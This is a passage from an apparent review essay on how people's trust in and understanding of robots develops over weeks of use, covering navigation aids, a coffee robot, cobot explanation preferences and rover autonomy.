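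Participants increasingly agreed that they could understand their surroundings from the robot's descriptions (p = 0.007), but the study did not test whether they could. Their confidence about how to act in difficult situations did not rise significantly. Some also learned to read the robot's movements. One woman worked out that when it backed up, turned a little and tried again, it was searching for a way through, so she waited instead of stepping in. This interpretation is useful only when the robot is in fact searching. In the third week, it repeatedly got stuck beside a slanted wall that its sensors had detected too late. It correctly announced the wall each time but did not say that it could not free itself, so someone who had learned to be patient with it might have waited there for a long time.

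The robot also had trouble telling a queue from a crowd, so participants had to ask bystanders. The robot could not tell participants it was unsure, because the researchers had instructed the language model not to use phrases such as "I do not know" or "I cannot judge". This kept the messages short but removed the kind of signal that had helped players of the scouting game decide when to overrule their robot.

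### Trust that grows while the robot stays the same

Trust can rise over repeated meetings even if a robot keeps making mistakes. *What Do the Face and Voice Reveal?* (Alzahrani, Nasir and colleagues, 2025) studied people who met a NAO robot in several sessions. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a paper on robot failures, reports that these people said they trusted the robot more over time, although its error rate stayed constant, and that their smiles and steadier voices also suggested growing trust.

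The rise in trust is easier to interpret than most because the robot's error rate stayed constant, so the robot did not become more trustworthy. Some people may have trusted it too little at first, while others may have come to trust it too much. They may also have learned when to expect mistakes, which would let them rely on it more safely. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* favours predictability as an explanation and cites professional dancers who gradually came to trust an erratic robot as they got better at anticipating its movements. Asking people to predict the next error would show whether they had learned the pattern of errors or just got used to the robot.

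Repeat customers of a coffee-making robot seem to have learned which step might fail. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied reactions to robot errors in a public setting. Among people who used the robot more than once, 71% tended to stop filming it, and 43% tended to leave it to work, for example by walking away or looking at their phones. But 43% also reacted when a step that had previously failed went right. One said "oh it worked this time" as the robot picked up a coffee capsule. These people were evidently watching for a particular fault, which is a sign of the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. The percentages match five and three people out of seven, so the group was probably very small. People may also have stopped filming because the novelty had worn off.

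The users with the longest experience worked with a planning system that has no body. Kahr and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, interviewed logistics experts who had used it for several years. The experts had come to trust the system even though they could list its flaws. Inconsistency and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted that trust. An update can make a system more reliable but its users' trust less well calibrated, because what they have learned applies to the old version.

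The experts also overrode decisions they knew to be correct in order to protect their colleagues' well-being, a goal that the system's plan had not served. If these choices were only counted as rejected advice, they would look like undertrust, because the experts' reason for them came out only in interviews.

Very few studies follow people for weeks or longer and compare their trust with a robot's reliability or with their tested understanding. Gebellí and colleagues tested understanding but did not measure trust. Hata and colleagues recorded people's reliance, also without testing what they understood. Alzahrani and colleagues come closest, since they collected repeated trust ratings for a robot with a known error rate, but they did so over a series of sessions and not in people's daily work. Hata and colleagues note that researchers still mostly evaluate navigation aids in trials of a few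 hours.

### What people ask for while they work

People building something with a robot seem to want less explanation than researchers tend to offer. Pro²Future's *Insights from HRI 2026* (2026) summarises a study by Verena Szojak, a researcher at this Austrian centre. Participants assembled a bicycle with a cobot, a robot arm designed to work next to people. They said what they were thinking as they worked and gave interviews. They wanted to know the cobot's current state at all times, and they preferred guidance specific to the situation over general explanations of how the system worked. They also liked short texts and light signals.

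Two earlier accounts appear to describe the same project. *Adaptive Explainability in Human-Robot Collaboration*, also from Pro²Future, reports that demand for guidance was especially high during unexpected events. *Adaptive Explaianability for Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing* (2025) lists the events that the researchers staged, including delays, wrong parts and ambiguous movements. The setting was a laboratory, so the participants' wishes may differ from those of factory workers who have used the same cobot for a year and know its delays well.

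Think-aloud catches confusion as it happens, before people work out what went wrong and forget they were confused. It can also create some of the demand it records, because people who have to keep talking will comment on pauses they might otherwise have ignored. It shows what people would like, but not whether it would help them. Pro²Future states that simple formats significantly improve usability, but establishing that would require comparing cobots with and without them.

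The patrol robot already had much of what the people in the assembly study wanted, with lights and a screen to show its status and instructions for fixing it when it failed. Yet after using it for five weeks, the staff could still only guess how it detected a door. Status lights may give people what they need to keep working smoothly, but they reveal little about when a robot's judgement will fail.

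### A rover that made more of its own decisions

Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), in *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, spent two years observing scientists who worked with a remote exploration rover. They concluded that the obstacles to common ground differed with the rover's level of autonomy. Suppose a rover carries out each command literally and sends back a picture of bare sand. The scientists may have misjudged where it was standing, and a description of its surroundings would clear up the misunderstanding. If the rover chooses its own route, it may send back a good picture of the wrong rock, and the scientists would need it to explain why it went there.

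No single session could have shown this shift. But over two years, the scientists' experience and other things change along with the robot's autonomy, and observers cannot hold them constant. Short experiments are better for testing whether a particular remedy works because they can control these factors.

In *Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (2008), Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh gave people a "robot proxy", software that commented on their plans before the robot carried them out. People with the proxy performed better on an exploration task and understood more accurately what the robot could do. They also felt more effective and had a stronger sense of collaboration.

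This supports Gebellí and colleagues' view that the ward lacked feedback, and it suggests that feedback would be more useful when staff set up an alert than during one. Staff scheduled the patrol robot's rounds and chose which rooms should have closed-door alerts. When a nurse switched one on, the robot could have told her that a trolley in the doorway might set it off.
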